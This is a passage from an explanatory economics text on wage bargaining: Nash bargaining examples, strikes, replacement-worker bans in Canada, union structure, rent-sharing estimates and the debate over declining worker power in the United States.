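Suppose an employer with L workers could add 100 − L a week to its revenue by hiring one more. This amount, the marginal product of labour, falls from 100 for the first worker to 40 for the sixtieth. The employer has 60 workers, each of whom could earn 40 elsewhere. If one of them leaves, the employer loses 40 a week. She could earn that much elsewhere, so there is no surplus to share and her wage is 40, provided the others' pay doesn't change when she goes. If all 60 leave, the employer loses 4,200 a week, or 70 per worker. The surplus is now 30 per worker, and with equal bargaining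 weights the wage is 55.

Leaving together may also worsen the workers' fallback, since 60 people would be competing for the same vacancies. If this cut what each could earn elsewhere from 40 to 20, the union wage would be only 45.

### Bargaining over pay, or over pay and jobs

A union can also negotiate over how many people the employer hires. *Wage Bargaining and Employment Revisited* (Haake, Upmann and Duman, 2020) distinguishes two versions of the standard model, which Ian McDonald and Robert Solow set out in 1981. In right-to-manage bargaining, the two sides agree on a wage and the employer then decides how many people to employ. In efficient bargaining, they agree on the wage and the number of jobs at the same time.

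Assume that the union wants the largest total gain for its members, L × (w − 40). Under right-to-manage bargaining, the employer hires until the last worker adds exactly what she costs, so L = 100 − w. Its profit is then (100 − w)²/2, and the asymmetric Nash solution is the wage that maximises

[(100 − w)(w − 40)]^β × [(100 − w)²/2]^(1−β).

Taking logarithms and setting the derivative to zero gives

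β / (w − 40) = (2 − β) / (100 − w),

which simplifies to w = 40 + 30β.

Under efficient bargaining, the two sides first maximize the surplus by adding jobs until another worker would produce no more than the 40 she could earn elsewhere, which happens at 60 jobs. The surplus is then 1,800, and the union gets 1,800β, or 30β for each of the 60 workers, so the wage is again 40 + 30β. The table shows both outcomes at β = ½.

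| | Right-to-manage | Efficient bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| Wage | 55 | 55 |
| Employment | 45 | 60 |
| Workers' total gain | 675 | 900 |
| Profit | 1,012.5 | 900 |
| Total surplus | 1,687.5 | 1,800 |

Under the right-to-manage outcome, the workers and the employer together gain 112.5 a week less than they could. For example, with 60 jobs at a wage of 52, the workers would gain 720 and the employer 1,080, so both would be better off than with 45 jobs at a wage of 55.

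Under efficient bargaining at a wage of 55, however, the last 15 workers each cost more than they bring in, so the employer would like to dismiss them as soon as the deal is signed. The union therefore needs an enforceable promise about jobs, such as a manning rule or a guarantee against redundancies.

Haake and colleagues judge the evidence mixed on which model fits real negotiations. They also show that the two sides can reach the efficient outcome without discussing pay and jobs at the same time. The two sides can alternate, bargaining over jobs at a given wage and then over the wage at that number of jobs. Starting from a wage of 70 in the example, they agree on 40 jobs, then a wage of 60, then about 53 jobs, and eventually reach 60 jobs and a wage of 55. This works because Nash's rule satisfies the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The 15 jobs are lost under right-to-manage bargaining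 because the employer alone decides the number of jobs.

### Why employers may keep jobs off the table

The employer in the example earns 112.5 more when the union has no say over employment, even though the total surplus is smaller. Dowrick (1985), in *Why Employers Prefer Not to Bargain Over Jobs*, explained this by the threat of job losses. If the wage rises from 55 to 56 under right-to-manage bargaining, the employer pays 45 more to its 45 workers, but they gain only about 30 because one job worth 15 to them disappears. With 60 guaranteed jobs, the same rise would cost the employer 60 and give the workers all of it. Workers therefore press less hard when asking for more puts their jobs at risk, and the employer keeps 60% of the surplus instead of half.

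The stronger the union, the more the employer gains by deciding on jobs alone.

| Union's weight β | Wage | Profit if they bargain over the wage only | Profit if they bargain over wage and jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 47.5 | 1,378 | 1,350 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 1,012.5 | 900 |
| 0.75 | 62.5 | 703 | 450 |
| 1 | 70 | 450 | 0 |

Dowrick proved that the employer's share of the surplus is larger under wage-only bargaining whenever the union's attitude to risk takes a common form, constant relative risk aversion. The surplus itself is smaller, so a larger share doesn't guarantee more profit. He proved that profit is also higher if the union is neutral towards risk and the employer's labour demand curve is a straight line, as here, or curves inwards. He argued that this result probably holds more widely.

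Both sides would prefer 60 jobs at a wage of 52 to 45 jobs at 55, but Dowrick argued that the employer may not offer job guarantees in return for the lower wage because the union may be unable to commit to it. Once workers know they can win guarantees, they have less reason to hold back on pay, and the wage returns to 55. He concluded that the power to decide what is negotiated is a form of bargaining power that β leaves out.

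The economist Andrew Oswald gave a different reason why unions and employers seldom bargain explicitly over employment. If an employer lays off the newest workers first, most union members are safe, so the union has little reason to care about the number of jobs. In the example, a union that cared only about the wage would get 60 at equal weights, with 40 jobs and a profit of 800, because fear of job losses would no longer restrain it. Dowrick cited the year-long British miners' strike over pit closures as evidence that workers do care about other people's jobs. Both explanations could be right for different unions.

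### What each side lives on during a strike

For a union and an employer who expect to keep dealing with each other, the impasse payoffs are mainly what each side lives on during a strike. Suppose the two sides have settled on 60 jobs, which yield 70 per worker, and have equal weights. The earlier formula for impasse payoffs then gives these wages:

| During the strike | Striker's income | Employer's earnings per striker | Agreed wage |
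|---|---|---|---|
| Strikers find temporary work, production stops | 40 | 0 | 55 |
| The union adds strike pay of 10 | 50 | 0 | 60 |
| The employer sells from stock | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| The employer hires replacements | 40 | 20 | 45 |

These payoffs usually change as a strike goes on. In *Wage Bargaining with Time Varying Threats* (1994), Peter Cramton and Joseph Tracy worked out how much each stage counts. Let w₁ be the wage the two sides would agree on if the early conditions lasted for the whole dispute, and w₂ the wage if the later conditions applied from the start. If both sides know how valuable the work is, they agree at the outset on

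(1 − γ)w₁ + γw₂, where γ = (e^(−rτ) − e^(−rT)) / (1 − e^(−rT)).

Here r is the interest rate, T is the length of the contract and τ is the time at which conditions change. With an interest rate of 10%, a three-year contract and a change after 30 days, γ is 97%. An employer with a month's stock therefore gains very little from it. If the stock would hold the wage at 50 while it lasted, and the wage would otherwise be 55, the employer and the union agree on about 54.8.

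The later stage has this much influence even if the strike ends before reaching it, or never starts. Economists who record only what the two sides live on in the first weeks of a strike could therefore badly misjudge each side's bargaining position. For the same reason, a law that delays a strike by a few weeks should have little effect on the wage.

### Why strikes happen at all

A strike is wasteful because it loses output that the two sides could have shared if they had agreed at the start on the wage they end up with. If each side knew everything about the other, they should usually see this and settle without a strike. Cramton and Tracy argue that strikes happen because the employer knows how much the work is worth and the union doesn't. The employer would claim that business is bad even in a good year, but it can show that the claim is true by enduring a strike.

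A simplified version has only two possibilities. Suppose the workers bring in either 70 or 68 each per week, strikers earn 40 elsewhere and the employer earns nothing during a strike. If the union knew the true figure, the wage would be 55 or 54. The union asks for 55:

1. An employer whose workers bring in 70 can accept and keep 15 per worker. It could instead sit through a strike, pretend that the figure is 68 and then pay 54. If the strike takes up one sixteenth of the contract, it would keep 16 for the other fifteen sixteenths, which also averages 15. It gains nothing by pretending, so it accepts.
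2. An employer whose workers bring in 68 would keep 13 by accepting. By sitting through the same strike and then paying 54, it keeps an average of 13.125, so it prefers the strike.

In a three-year contract, one sixteenth is about 68 days. A shorter strike wouldn't show the union which kind of employer it faces, because the more profitable kind would be willing to endure it too. The union could avoid any strike by asking for 54, which both kinds would accept. But asking for 55 gets it more on average if it thinks there is at least a 47% chance that the figure is 70. In this example, a difference of less than 3% in what the workers bring in can cause a strike of more than two months.

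The theory implies that longer strikes should end in lower wages, since struggling employers hold out longest. Cramton, Gunderson and Tracy (1999), in *The Effect of Collective Bargaining Legislation on Strikes and Wages*, tested this using Canadian private-sector negotiations involving at least 500 workers between 1967 and 1993. About one negotiation in six led to a strike, and the average strike lasted 59 days. A simple comparison showed no decline in wages as strikes grew longer. When they accounted for the same negotiation determining both the wage and the strike, wages fell by about 8% per 100 days of strike. The support for the theory therefore depends on the statistical method, and nobody can test the theory directly because researchers, like the union, don't observe what the employer knows privately.

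Cramton and colleagues also note that a union can make a milder threat than a strike, which is to "hold out". Its members keep working under the expired contract while putting pressure on the employer, so their fallback is the old wage. As the theory predicts, unions that had won large real wage increases in the previous contract were less likely to strike.

### Stocks, replacements and benefits for strikers

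In Cramton and Tracy's simulations, strikes last longer when they are going to become more expensive. When a strike costs a quarter of the value of the work throughout, the average strike lasts 32 days. When the cost rises to three quarters after 30 days, for example because stocks run out, the average is 61 days. Higher costs later on widen the gap between the wages that profitable and struggling employers would pay. A profitable employer then has more to gain by posing as a struggling one, so a struggling employer has to endure a longer strike to prove that it is struggling. If the cost instead drops to 5% after 30 days, because the employer has trained replacements, the average is 7 days.

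The effect of benefits for strikers also depends on when they start. In a second set of simulations, the average strike lasts 46 days when strikers receive 35% of the average value of their work. Extra strike pay that brings this to 45% for the first 60 days lengthens the average strike to 66 days. The same extra money, paid as a public benefit that starts only after 60 days, lengthens it to 50 days. But the late benefit raises the wage much more, because by the formula above, the period after day 60 has about 93% of the weight in the simulated 2.7-year contracts.

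Cramton and Tracy use this to explain why New York and Rhode Island, at the time of their paper, made strikers wait eight and seven weeks respectively for unemployment benefits. Unions gained most of the bargaining advantage, and the states paid little because most strikes ended before the benefits began. The effect also depends on who funds the benefits. In a 1971 strike at New York Telephone, strikers received $49 million in unemployment benefits, of which the company had to fund $40 million. In the simulations, benefits funded entirely by the employer raise wages substantially but don't change how quickly strikes end.

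### Do bans on replacement workers raise wages?

A ban on replacement workers removes one of the employer's sources of income during a strike, so the theory predicts higher wages. It also predicts longer strikes, because the employer can no longer reduce its costs as the strike goes on. Researchers can test these predictions in Canada, where provinces make most of the labour law. Quebec has banned temporary replacements since 1978 and British Columbia since 1993, and Ontario banned them from 1993 to 1995.

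In *Impacts of Strike Replacement Bans in Canada* (1999), Cramton, Gunderson and Tracy estimate that a ban on replacing striking workers raises the chance that a negotiation leads to a strike from 14.7% to 26.9%, and the average length of a strike from 54 to 86 days. They estimate that the ban also raises real wages by 4.4% over the life of a contract. Each contract starts from the previous wage, so the effect accumulates to about 14% in the long run. For an average bargaining unit of 1,531 workers, they estimate a wage gain of 3.9 million Canadian dollars per contract and a cost of 1.9 million from the additional strikes. If the two sides share that cost equally, the union gains 2.9 million and the employer loses 4.8 million.

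Employers in the United States may hire replacements for striking workers, and Cramton and Tracy found that unions there strike less when the risk of replacement is higher. They estimate in *The Use of Replacement Workers in Union Contract Negotiations* that a ban on replacements would have led to 30% more strikes between 1982 and 1989.

Other studies of Canada disagree with much of this, including the effect on wages. John Budd found that bans on replacement workers had no significant effect on wages or strikes in manufacturing contracts from 1965 to 1985. Dachis and Hebdon (2010), in *The Laws of Unintended Consequence*, found that bans lowered wages by about 3.6% between 1978 and 2008. Tu (2012), in *The Impact of Replacement Worker Legislation on Work Stoppages and Wage Settlements*, found slower wage growth under a ban in data from 1967 to 2009. Dachis and Hebdon suggest that firms may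 have invested less in provinces with bans, which would lower wages only after some years.

The findings on strikes conflict too. Tu found longer stoppages, but *The Impact of Anti-Temporary Replacement Legislation on Work Stoppages* (Duffy and Johnson, 2009) found that strikes became more frequent and shorter, with no significant effect on total days lost after a ban had been in force for two years. *The Impact of Collective Bargaining Legislation on Strike Activity and Wage Settlements* (Campolieti, Hebdon and Dachis, 2014) found that labour laws, including these bans, had no significant effect on how often strikes occur.

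So few provinces have changed their law that all these estimates depend heavily on Quebec. Cramton and colleagues acknowledge this about their own result, and Dachis and Hebdon's negative effect loses statistical significance when they leave Quebec out. This makes it hard to separate the effect of a ban from whatever else was happening in Quebec at the time. The theory's prediction may hold for the first few contracts, but the Canadian evidence doesn't establish the size of the effect, or even its direction in the long run.

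Dachis and Hebdon found that laws guaranteeing strikers their old jobs back lowered wages by 5.3%, and the result held when they excluded Quebec. This is hard for the theory to explain, because such laws should strengthen a union by making strikes less risky for its members.

### Canada's new federal rules

Since June 2025, a ban on replacement workers has also covered federally regulated industries, such as banks, airlines and railways. The previous federal rule, which Dachis and Hebdon considered rarely enforceable, prohibited replacements only if the employer used them to undermine the union. In Employment and Social Development Canada's *Protecting Canadian Labour* (2025), the government justified the change partly by saying that replacements can "tip the scales" in bargaining.

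Under the rules described in the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Canada Labour Code related to replacement workers* (2025), employers can no longer give strikers' work to contractors, volunteers or anyone hired after the notice to bargain. Union members also can't cross the picket line during a full strike. There are exceptions for threats to health, safety, property or the environment, but the employer must first offer the necessary work to the strikers. A court can fine an employer up to $100,000 for each day of a violation.

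Early cases suggest that the authorities read the exceptions narrowly. According to Canadian HR Reporter's *Bank of Canada reprimand highlights limits of new rules for replacement workers* (2026), Canada's labour board has twice ordered the Bank of Canada to stop using contractors in place of striking security staff. But the board has also confirmed that the law forbids only certain kinds of replacements.

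Federal ministers can also affect these negotiations by stopping strikes, as they have done at railways, ports and airlines under section 107 of the labour code. Lord (2026) reports in *Labour bill will test limits of Ottawa's power to quash strikes* that Bill C-39, introduced in September 2026, would change that section.

If a union and an airline both expect the minister to end any strike within two weeks, the strike itself has less than 2% of the weight in a three-year contract by Cramton and Tracy's formula. The contract they negotiate depends mainly on the settlement they expect after the government steps in. A ban on replacement workers would then do little for the union, because the airline would not have to get through a long strike without them.

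Governments can also limit a strike by declaring some services essential, which requires part of the workforce to keep working. This reduces the employer's losses, and Dachis and Hebdon found that it lowered public-sector wages by 2.1%. Where the law replaces strikes with compulsory arbitration, they found wages 1.2% higher, though the statistical evidence is weak. An arbitrator has no financial interest in the award and may give less weight to the employer's costs than the employer would.

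### One union or several?

Workers at one employer can bargain in separate groups. German pilots, doctors and train drivers have all left joint negotiations to bargain through their own unions. The train drivers fought the railway company for almost a year to get a separate agreement.

Whether two groups of workers gain by forming a joint union depends on how well the employer can manage with only one of them. Suppose the groups are equally large, together bring in 1,000 a week, have no other income and bargain with the employer at equal weights. A joint union would get 500, or 250 for each group. If the groups bargain separately, each can threaten only its own strike.

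| Weekly revenue if one group strikes | Each group's pay with separate unions | Each group's pay with a joint union | Profit with separate unions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 50 | 250 | 900 |
| 500 | 250 | 250 | 500 |
| 400 | 300 | 250 | 400 |
| 0 | 333 | 250 | 333 |

In the first row, the groups are close substitutes. The employer loses only 100 when one stops work, so each union gets half of that. The 60 workers at the start gained by bargaining together because they, too, were close substitutes for one another. In the last row, neither group can produce anything without the other, so either union can shut down the whole business. Each union takes half of what remains after the other's pay. The two unions and the employer therefore each get a third of the 1,000, which gives the workers two thirds in total.

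Henrik Horn and Asher Wolinsky concluded in 1988 that workers who can replace each other should bargain together, while those who need each other do better bargaining separately. Pilots and train drivers fit the second case well, because planes and trains can't run without them.

In *The Structure of Firm-Specific Labour Unions*, Upmann and Müller (2013) find that separate unions have an advantage in more cases when the two sides also bargain over the number of jobs. In their model, at least one group of workers always does better on its own than in a joint union, and sometimes both do. The employer earns less when it faces two unions, which may explain why employers resist such splits.

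Upmann and Müller describe two ways bargaining changes when two groups of workers form a joint union. The joint union's bargaining weight lies between those of the two groups, so the stronger group loses some of its power by joining. The joint union also takes into account that higher pay for one group leaves less for the other, so it asks for less. In extreme cases, a joint union that cares only about its members' total gain may leave one group with no more than the competitive wage.

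The model assumes that the employer can't produce anything without at least a few workers from each group. Either union can therefore stop production, even if the groups are otherwise good substitutes. This assumption probably explains much of the advantage of separate unions in the model. It fits an airline better than a warehouse where the day shift could cover for the night shift.

Theorists mostly find that workers at competing firms gain from forming a joint union. If only one firm's workers strike or win higher wages, that firm can lose customers to a rival. A union that covers both firms removes much of this risk, so it can demand higher wages.

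## How large a share of the surplus do workers get?

The examples so far have assumed a bargaining weight, β, usually one half. Economists who infer β from how closely wages follow a firm's productivity tend to get about a tenth. Yet a worker whom two employers want, or whose union can stop production, may receive much more than a tenth of the surplus. Both can be true because a worker's share of each extra pound her job yields can differ from her share of the whole surplus.

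### Why the share is hard to measure

Rearranging the wage formula gives the weight:

β = (w − d_w) / (p − d_w − d_f).

Payroll records show the wage w, but an economist has to estimate the job's output p and the two fallbacks. In the running example, the job yields 1,000, the worker's fallback is 400, the firm's is 0, and equal weights give a wage of 700. The table shows what an economist who saw that wage would conclude if they got one of the other figures wrong.

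| Economist's assumption | Implied β |
|---|---|
| All figures correct | 0.50 |
| Worker's fallback is 200 | 0.63 |
| Worker's fallback is 600 | 0.25 |
| Employer's fallback is 200 | 0.75 |
| Job yields 1,200 | 0.38 |

The mistake in the last row is easy to make because company accounts show value added, which is revenue minus the cost of materials and other purchased inputs. Value added per worker might be 1,200 a week, but if the employer spends 200 of that on the worker's machine, only 1,000 is left to divide. The accounts also give an average over all workers, which can be well above what the firm would lose if one of them left.

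Economists can avoid some of these problems by measuring how the wage responds when the job's output changes, as in the earlier example with the wage of 580. Most evidence on β therefore comes from studies of rent sharing, the extent to which wages rise when an employer becomes more productive or profitable.

### From an elasticity to a weight

Researchers usually report rent sharing as an elasticity, the percentage by which wages rise when value added per worker rises by 1%. Jäger and colleagues show how to convert it. Each extra pound of output adds β pounds to the wage, so the elasticity is β × p/w, and

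β = elasticity × w/p.

With equal weights, a 10% rise in output from 1,000 to 1,100 raises the wage from 700 to 750, or 7.1%. The elasticity of the wage with respect to output is therefore 0.71, and multiplying it by the ratio of wage to output, 700/1,000, gives the worker's weight of one half. If the worker's weight β is 0.1, the same rise in output raises the wage from 460 to 470, or 2.2%. The elasticity is then 0.22, more than twice the weight.

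An employer won't normally pay more than the job yields, so w/p is at most 1 and the elasticity is an upper bound on β. The lower the worker's fallback, the further β lies below the elasticity. If the elasticity is 0.1 and the employer's fallback is zero, β is about 0.09 when the worker's fallback is 90% of output, but only 0.04 when it is 40%. Jäger and colleagues caution that without strong assumptions about the fallback, it may be impossible to infer β from an elasticity. They note that measuring changes in pounds instead of percentages would remove this particular difficulty.

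A 2015 study by David Card and co-authors found a lower elasticity for women than for men. Women may have a smaller bargaining weight, or the same weight and a fallback closer to what they produce. If the second explanation is right, women also receive a larger share of their output as wages, which researchers could check if they could measure each person's output.

The elasticity also depends on whether researchers compare wages with output or with the surplus. With equal weights, a 10% rise in the surplus of 600 adds 30 to the wage, or 4.3%. The same bargain has an elasticity of 0.71 with respect to output and 0.43 with respect to the surplus. Multiplying the second figure by the ratio of the wage to the surplus gives the worker's weight, β. That ratio can be more than 1, so an elasticity with respect to the surplus is not always an upper bound on β.

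### Where the figure of a tenth comes from

Card, Cardoso and colleagues (2018), in *Firms and Labor Market Inequality*, reviewed studies that match individual workers to their firms and found that the elasticity of wages with respect to value added per worker lies between 0.05 and 0.15. Productive firms often employ workers with greater skills, who would earn more anywhere. Matched data let researchers follow the same workers over time and so tell pay raises apart from changes in who the firm employs.

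Jäger and colleagues averaged the estimates from the most detailed studies, which combine changes in individual firms' performance with individual workers' wages. The average was 0.104, and they used 0.1 as the bargaining weight in their model. By their conversion, the true weight would be even lower if the estimates were accurate.

They preferred changes in individual firms because an industry-wide boom also improves workers' alternatives. Suppose β is 0.1 and every job in an industry yields 100 more, which raises each worker's fallback by 40. Her wage rises by 10 because her own job yields more and by 36 because her fallback is better. An economist who overlooked the fallback would conclude that β is 0.46.

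Other problems push the estimates down. If half of the variation in recorded productivity is accounting error, wages won't respond to that half, and the estimated elasticity will be about half the true one. An employer may also keep pay steady through good and bad years, so wages respond little to a temporary change even if workers get a large share of the surplus over a career. A tenth is therefore a reasonable summary of how much wages respond to firm-level changes, but a less certain guide to how the two sides divide the whole surplus.

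The figure of one half has much weaker support. Jäger and colleagues place it in the middle of the range that macroeconomists use, and they quote a textbook in which Pierre Cahuc and André Zylberberg write that economists have no "reliable order of magnitude" for workers' bargaining power. Economists usually choose the weight that would make hiring efficient in the model, which is not evidence of what workers actually get.

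### Germany's energy prices

Mertens, Müller and Neuschäffer (2025) estimated rent sharing in German manufacturing from changes in energy prices. Firms use different mixes of fuels, so a rise in the national price of gas hurts firms that rely on gas more than firms that use other fuels. The researchers combined each firm's earlier energy mix with national price changes to isolate changes in rents that the firm's workers or managers had not caused. They found that a 10% change in rents leads to a 2% change in wages, an elasticity of about 0.20.

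This figure measures wages against rents instead of value added, so it is not necessarily twice the usual estimate. If the firms' rents correspond to the surplus in Nash's formula, an elasticity of 0.20 implies a bargaining weight of 0.4 when rents equal half the wage bill and 0.2 when they equal all of it.

Wages also responded only to increases in energy prices, and on average workers did not benefit when prices fell. If β and the fallbacks stay constant, a fall in costs should raise wages by as much as an equal rise lowers them. A reluctance to cut pay cannot explain the difference, because it would make wages respond more to falls in energy prices than to rises. Perhaps employers can point to higher energy bills when they resist a pay claim, while workers find it harder to learn how much the firm saves when bills fall.

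### Sharing without bargaining

Wages can follow productivity even if nobody bargains. In a model by Card and colleagues, workers differ in how much they like each workplace, for reasons such as the commute or their coworkers. Each employer sets a wage and has to pay more to attract people who like the workplace less. Economists call the resulting ability to hold down pay monopsony power.

Here is a simple example of the same idea. Suppose nobody will work for less than 400, and the number of people who accept the job is proportional to how far the wage exceeds 400. Each worker produces 1,000. The employer's profit is the number of workers times its profit on each, so it chooses the wage that maximises

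(w − 400) × (1,000 − w).

Nash's symmetric rule maximises this product, so the wage is again 700. If each job yields 100 more, the employer raises the wage by 50. An economist would therefore estimate a bargaining weight of one half for these workers, even though they never made a demand.

A weight of 0.1 corresponds to an employer that would attract only 8% more workers by doubling the gap between its wage and 400. Such an employer has little reason to pay more, so it pays 460.

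Bargaining and wage-setting by the employer can explain the same wage, but they call for different remedies. Better strike pay could raise wages if workers bargain. If the employer simply sets the wage, a new bus line to rival workplaces might do more, because workers would change employers more easily.

A minimum wage can break the link between output and pay. In *When do employers share?*, Bassier and Budlender (2025) studied South African firms where the legal minimum holds wages up. When these firms became more productive, their revenue rose but their wages and employment did not, so the firms kept the gain.

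Suppose the law in the running example sets a minimum wage of 600, and the worker's weight is 0.1. Without the law she would earn 460, or 470 if the job's yield rose to 1,100. Since both are below the minimum, she earns 600 before and after the rise. The elasticity of her wage with respect to the yield is therefore zero, even though she receives 200 of the original surplus of 600, or a third. Researchers who average over many firms, some bound by a minimum wage, could thus find little rent sharing even where the law has given workers a substantial share.

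### When employers compete for the same worker

A rival employer's bid can raise a worker's pay without any change in her bargaining weight. Cahuc, Postel-Vinay and Robin (2006), in *Wage Bargaining with On-the-Job Search*, built this effect into a model, which they estimated for France. They objected that most applications of Nash bargaining ignore competition between employers and so attribute everything workers gain to bargaining power.

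In their model, an unemployed worker bargains with only her unemployment to fall back on. Once she has a job, she goes on receiving offers. When a second employer wants her, the two bid against each other, and the less productive one drops out when it has offered everything the job is worth to it. That final bid becomes her fallback with the winner. Leaving aside the value of future offers, her wage is

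p₂ + β(p₁ − p₂),

where p₁ is what she would produce for the winner and p₂ what she would produce for the loser.

The table applies this to a worker in the job that yields 1,000. The last column shows what an economist would infer from the wages in the second column if they always treated unemployment, worth 400, as her fallback.

| Rival employer | Wage if β = 0 | Wage if β = 0.1 | Weight wrongly inferred when β = 0 |
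|---|---|---|---|
| None, hired from unemployment | 400 | 460 | 0 |
| Job yielding 600 | 600 | 640 | 0.33 |
| Job yielding 800 | 800 | 820 | 0.67 |
| Job yielding 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |

A worker with no bargaining power can thus receive two thirds of what her job yields above unemployment. In the full model, an unemployed worker may accept less than 400 at first, because taking the job gives her a chance of attracting bids later. Her pay then rises without any improvement in her skills or β.

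Cahuc and colleagues found that competition between employers did more than bargaining to raise French wages above workers' income while out of work. They found no significant bargaining power among workers with low or intermediate skills, and modest bargaining power among highly skilled workers. Competing job offers could raise both a shop assistant's and an engineer's pay well above their income out of work, but only the engineer would gain much more by bargaining.

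The model also helps explain why workers can get a large share even when elasticities are small. If β is zero and the rival job yields 800, the wage stays at 800 when the current job's yield rises from 1,000 to 1,100. The worker already receives a large part of the total, but the employer keeps the whole increase.

These estimates depend on employers bidding openly against each other, which Hall and Milgrom think is uncommon. If employers refuse to match rival offers, a worker may still gain by moving, but the formula above no longer gives her wage, and the estimated weight would change.

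### Do unionised workers get more?

Svejnar (1986), in *Bargaining Power, Fear of Disagreement, and Wage Settlements*, estimated a bargaining model for twelve American companies and their unions, using data from the mid-1950s to the late 1970s. He extended the symmetric theory of Nash, Zeuthen and Harsanyi to let bargaining power differ between the two sides and vary with outside circumstances. His model also included each side's fear of disagreement, which with linear utility can be thought of as the gain that side would lose if talks failed. At β = ¼ in the running example, the worker would lose 150 and the employer 450, so the side with the larger weight also has more to lose.

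Svejnar found that bargaining outcomes usually differed from the symmetric solution and varied significantly with outside factors. For many of the companies and unions, his results also fitted a model of efficient bargaining over pay and jobs better than one in which the employer alone chooses employment. If these companies and unions did bargain over both, estimates that assume the employer always hires along its labor demand curve would use the wrong model.

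This evidence is more direct than a rent-sharing elasticity because it comes from actual negotiations. But twelve large bargaining relationships can't establish a typical bargaining weight for American workers, most of whom now have no union. Any such estimate also depends on how accurately the model represents what each side would have had during a dispute.

*Do Temporary Workers Face Higher Wage Markdowns?* (Luparello, 2025) compares two groups of workers in India's car industry who have similar qualifications and do comparable work. Permanent manual workers can bargain through unions, while temporary workers, whom plants hire through contractors, have no right to unionise. The study uses 440 yearly observations of plants between 2002 and 2020.

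Luparello measured the wage markdown, the share of a worker's contribution to revenue that the employer keeps. It was about 40% for temporary workers and 10% for permanent ones. If one more worker added 1,000 to revenue, a temporary worker would get about 600 and a permanent worker 900.

Luparello could not get these figures from production records alone. The records show how plants combine the two kinds of workers, but a plant might avoid temporary workers because they are harder to coordinate, which would look much like a difference in pay-setting power. He therefore also estimated how readily workers choose one plant over another when its pay rises. He then assumed that plants compete with one another in setting temporary workers' wages and bargain with unions over permanent workers' wages.

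The size of permanent workers' advantage over temporary workers depends on the second assumption, that permanent workers bargain over their wages. If the model instead assumes that plants set these wages without bargaining, the estimated markdown for permanent workers falls from 30% to 20% over the period, rather than staying at 10%. Permanent workers still do better than temporary ones in that case.

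The β implied by a 10% markdown depends on both sides' fallbacks, so it need not be 0.9. If a permanent worker produces 1,000 and earns 900, and the employer's fallback is zero, she gets five sixths of the surplus when her own fallback is 400 and half when it is 800. Wages can also be a small share of a plant's revenue even when the markdown is small. Permanent manual workers received only about 2% of revenue for most of the period, since plants also paid for parts, machinery and other staff.

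Luparello concluded that plants have a reason to hire temporary workers instead of permanent ones, because temporary workers have less bargaining power. The average worker's share could then fall even if unions kept the same weight in every negotiation, because union agreements would cover fewer workers.

### Has workers' power declined in the United States?

In *The Declining Worker Power Hypothesis*, Stansbury and Summers (2020) argued that since the early 1980s American workers have lost much of their ability to claim a share of companies' rents. They estimated that this loss is large enough to explain the entire fall in the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers.

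They pointed to several changes:

- Union membership in the private sector fell from over a third of workers at its peak in the 1950s to 6%, and the extra pay that union members receive also shrank somewhat.
- Large firms pay more than small ones for similar workers. This premium has fallen by about a third since the 1980s.
- Differences in pay between industries for similar workers have also narrowed by about a third. Stansbury and Summers argue that such differences largely reflect rents.
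- Pay seems to follow the fortunes of employers less closely than it did.

They attribute the loss mainly to weaker unions, a lower real minimum wage, and pressure from shareholders to cut labour costs. Many companies moved work to contractors, so a cleaner at a profitable bank may now work for a contractor and have no claim on the bank's profits.

Their "worker power" is broader than β, since it includes the threat that workers will form a union and the willingness of some companies to operate partly for their employees' benefit. It can also fall because employers' alternatives improve. In the running example, the wage drops from 700 to 600 if β falls from ½ to ⅓, and also if the employer's fallback rises from 0 to 200. But if the job then yielded 100 more, the wage would rise by 33 in the first case and 50 in the second. The weaker link between pay and employers' fortunes is therefore better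 evidence that β has fallen than the decline in union membership or wages.

The labour share can fall without any loss of bargaining power. When the employer's fallback is zero, Nash's formula gives

w/p = β + (1 − β) × d_w/p.

If the worker gets half the surplus (β = ½) and the job's output rises from 1,000 to 1,200 while the worker's fallback stays at 400, the wage rises from 700 to 800, but the worker's share of output falls from 70% to 67%. The labour share can therefore fall without any loss of bargaining power, so economists need other evidence to choose between explanations for its decline.

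Stansbury and Summers compare explanations by what each implies for profits and unemployment. Over the same period, companies became more profitable and more valuable relative to their assets, and prices rose further above costs. Unemployment also fell without raising inflation.

| Explanation | Labour share | Rents going to owners | Unemployment consistent with stable inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
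| Less worker power | Falls | Rise | Falls |
| More power over product prices | Falls | Rise | Hard to reconcile with a fall |
| More monopsony power | Falls | Rise | Hard to reconcile with a fall |
| Technology or globalisation in competitive markets | May fall | Hard to reconcile with a rise | No clear prediction |

If workers claim a smaller share, the argument goes, each new hire becomes more profitable and employers create more jobs, which lowers unemployment. A company with more power over prices instead sells less in order to charge more, so it needs fewer workers. An employer with more monopsony power may hold back hiring to avoid raising pay. *Declining worker power and American economic performance* (2020), Brookings' summary of Stansbury and Summers' work, also reports little evidence that labour markets have become more concentrated or that jobs have become harder to find.

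This test is useful but not decisive. Unemployment may have fallen for reasons that have little to do with bargaining, such as an ageing workforce that changes jobs less often. Several explanations can also be true at once. A company might gain power over prices, which creates more rents, while a weaker union leaves more of those rents to the company's owners.

Technology and globalisation can also reduce worker power by making it easier to replace workers or move production, and AI may now do the same. Stansbury and Summers accept that technology and globalisation played some role, but consider them less important because unions declined at similar rates in industries that do and do not face foreign competition, and much more steeply in the United States than in many other countries exposed to the same trends. They also cite two earlier studies that count against their view. Elsby, Hobijn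 and Şahin (2013) and Abdih and Danninger (2017) found that the decline of unions contributed to the fall in the labour share but was not the main cause.

More recent evidence has not settled the dispute. *Highly-Productive Firms and the Labour Share* (2025), by TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, describes an OECD study of 26 countries from the mid-1990s to 2017. Some of the most productive companies paid wages 40% lower than their peers did. This shows that high productivity does not guarantee high pay, but such companies may employ different workers or operate where workers have poor alternatives. In India's car industry, Luparello found that the labour share was four to eight times more sensitive to employers' power over wages than to their power over prices. This supports a labour-market explanation, though only for one industry in a very different economy.

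The dispute matters for policy because workers can share in monopoly profits. If a company's power over prices raises the job's yield from 1,000 to 1,100, a worker with equal bargaining weight earns 750 instead of 700. If a competition authority then removes that power, customers pay less, but the worker's wage falls by 50 unless her fallback also improves. Stansbury and Summers therefore argue that curbing companies' monopoly or monopsony power is unlikely to be enough to restore the labour share, and that policy should aim to rebuild workers' own power.

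## Do wages follow workers' alternatives in real labour markets?

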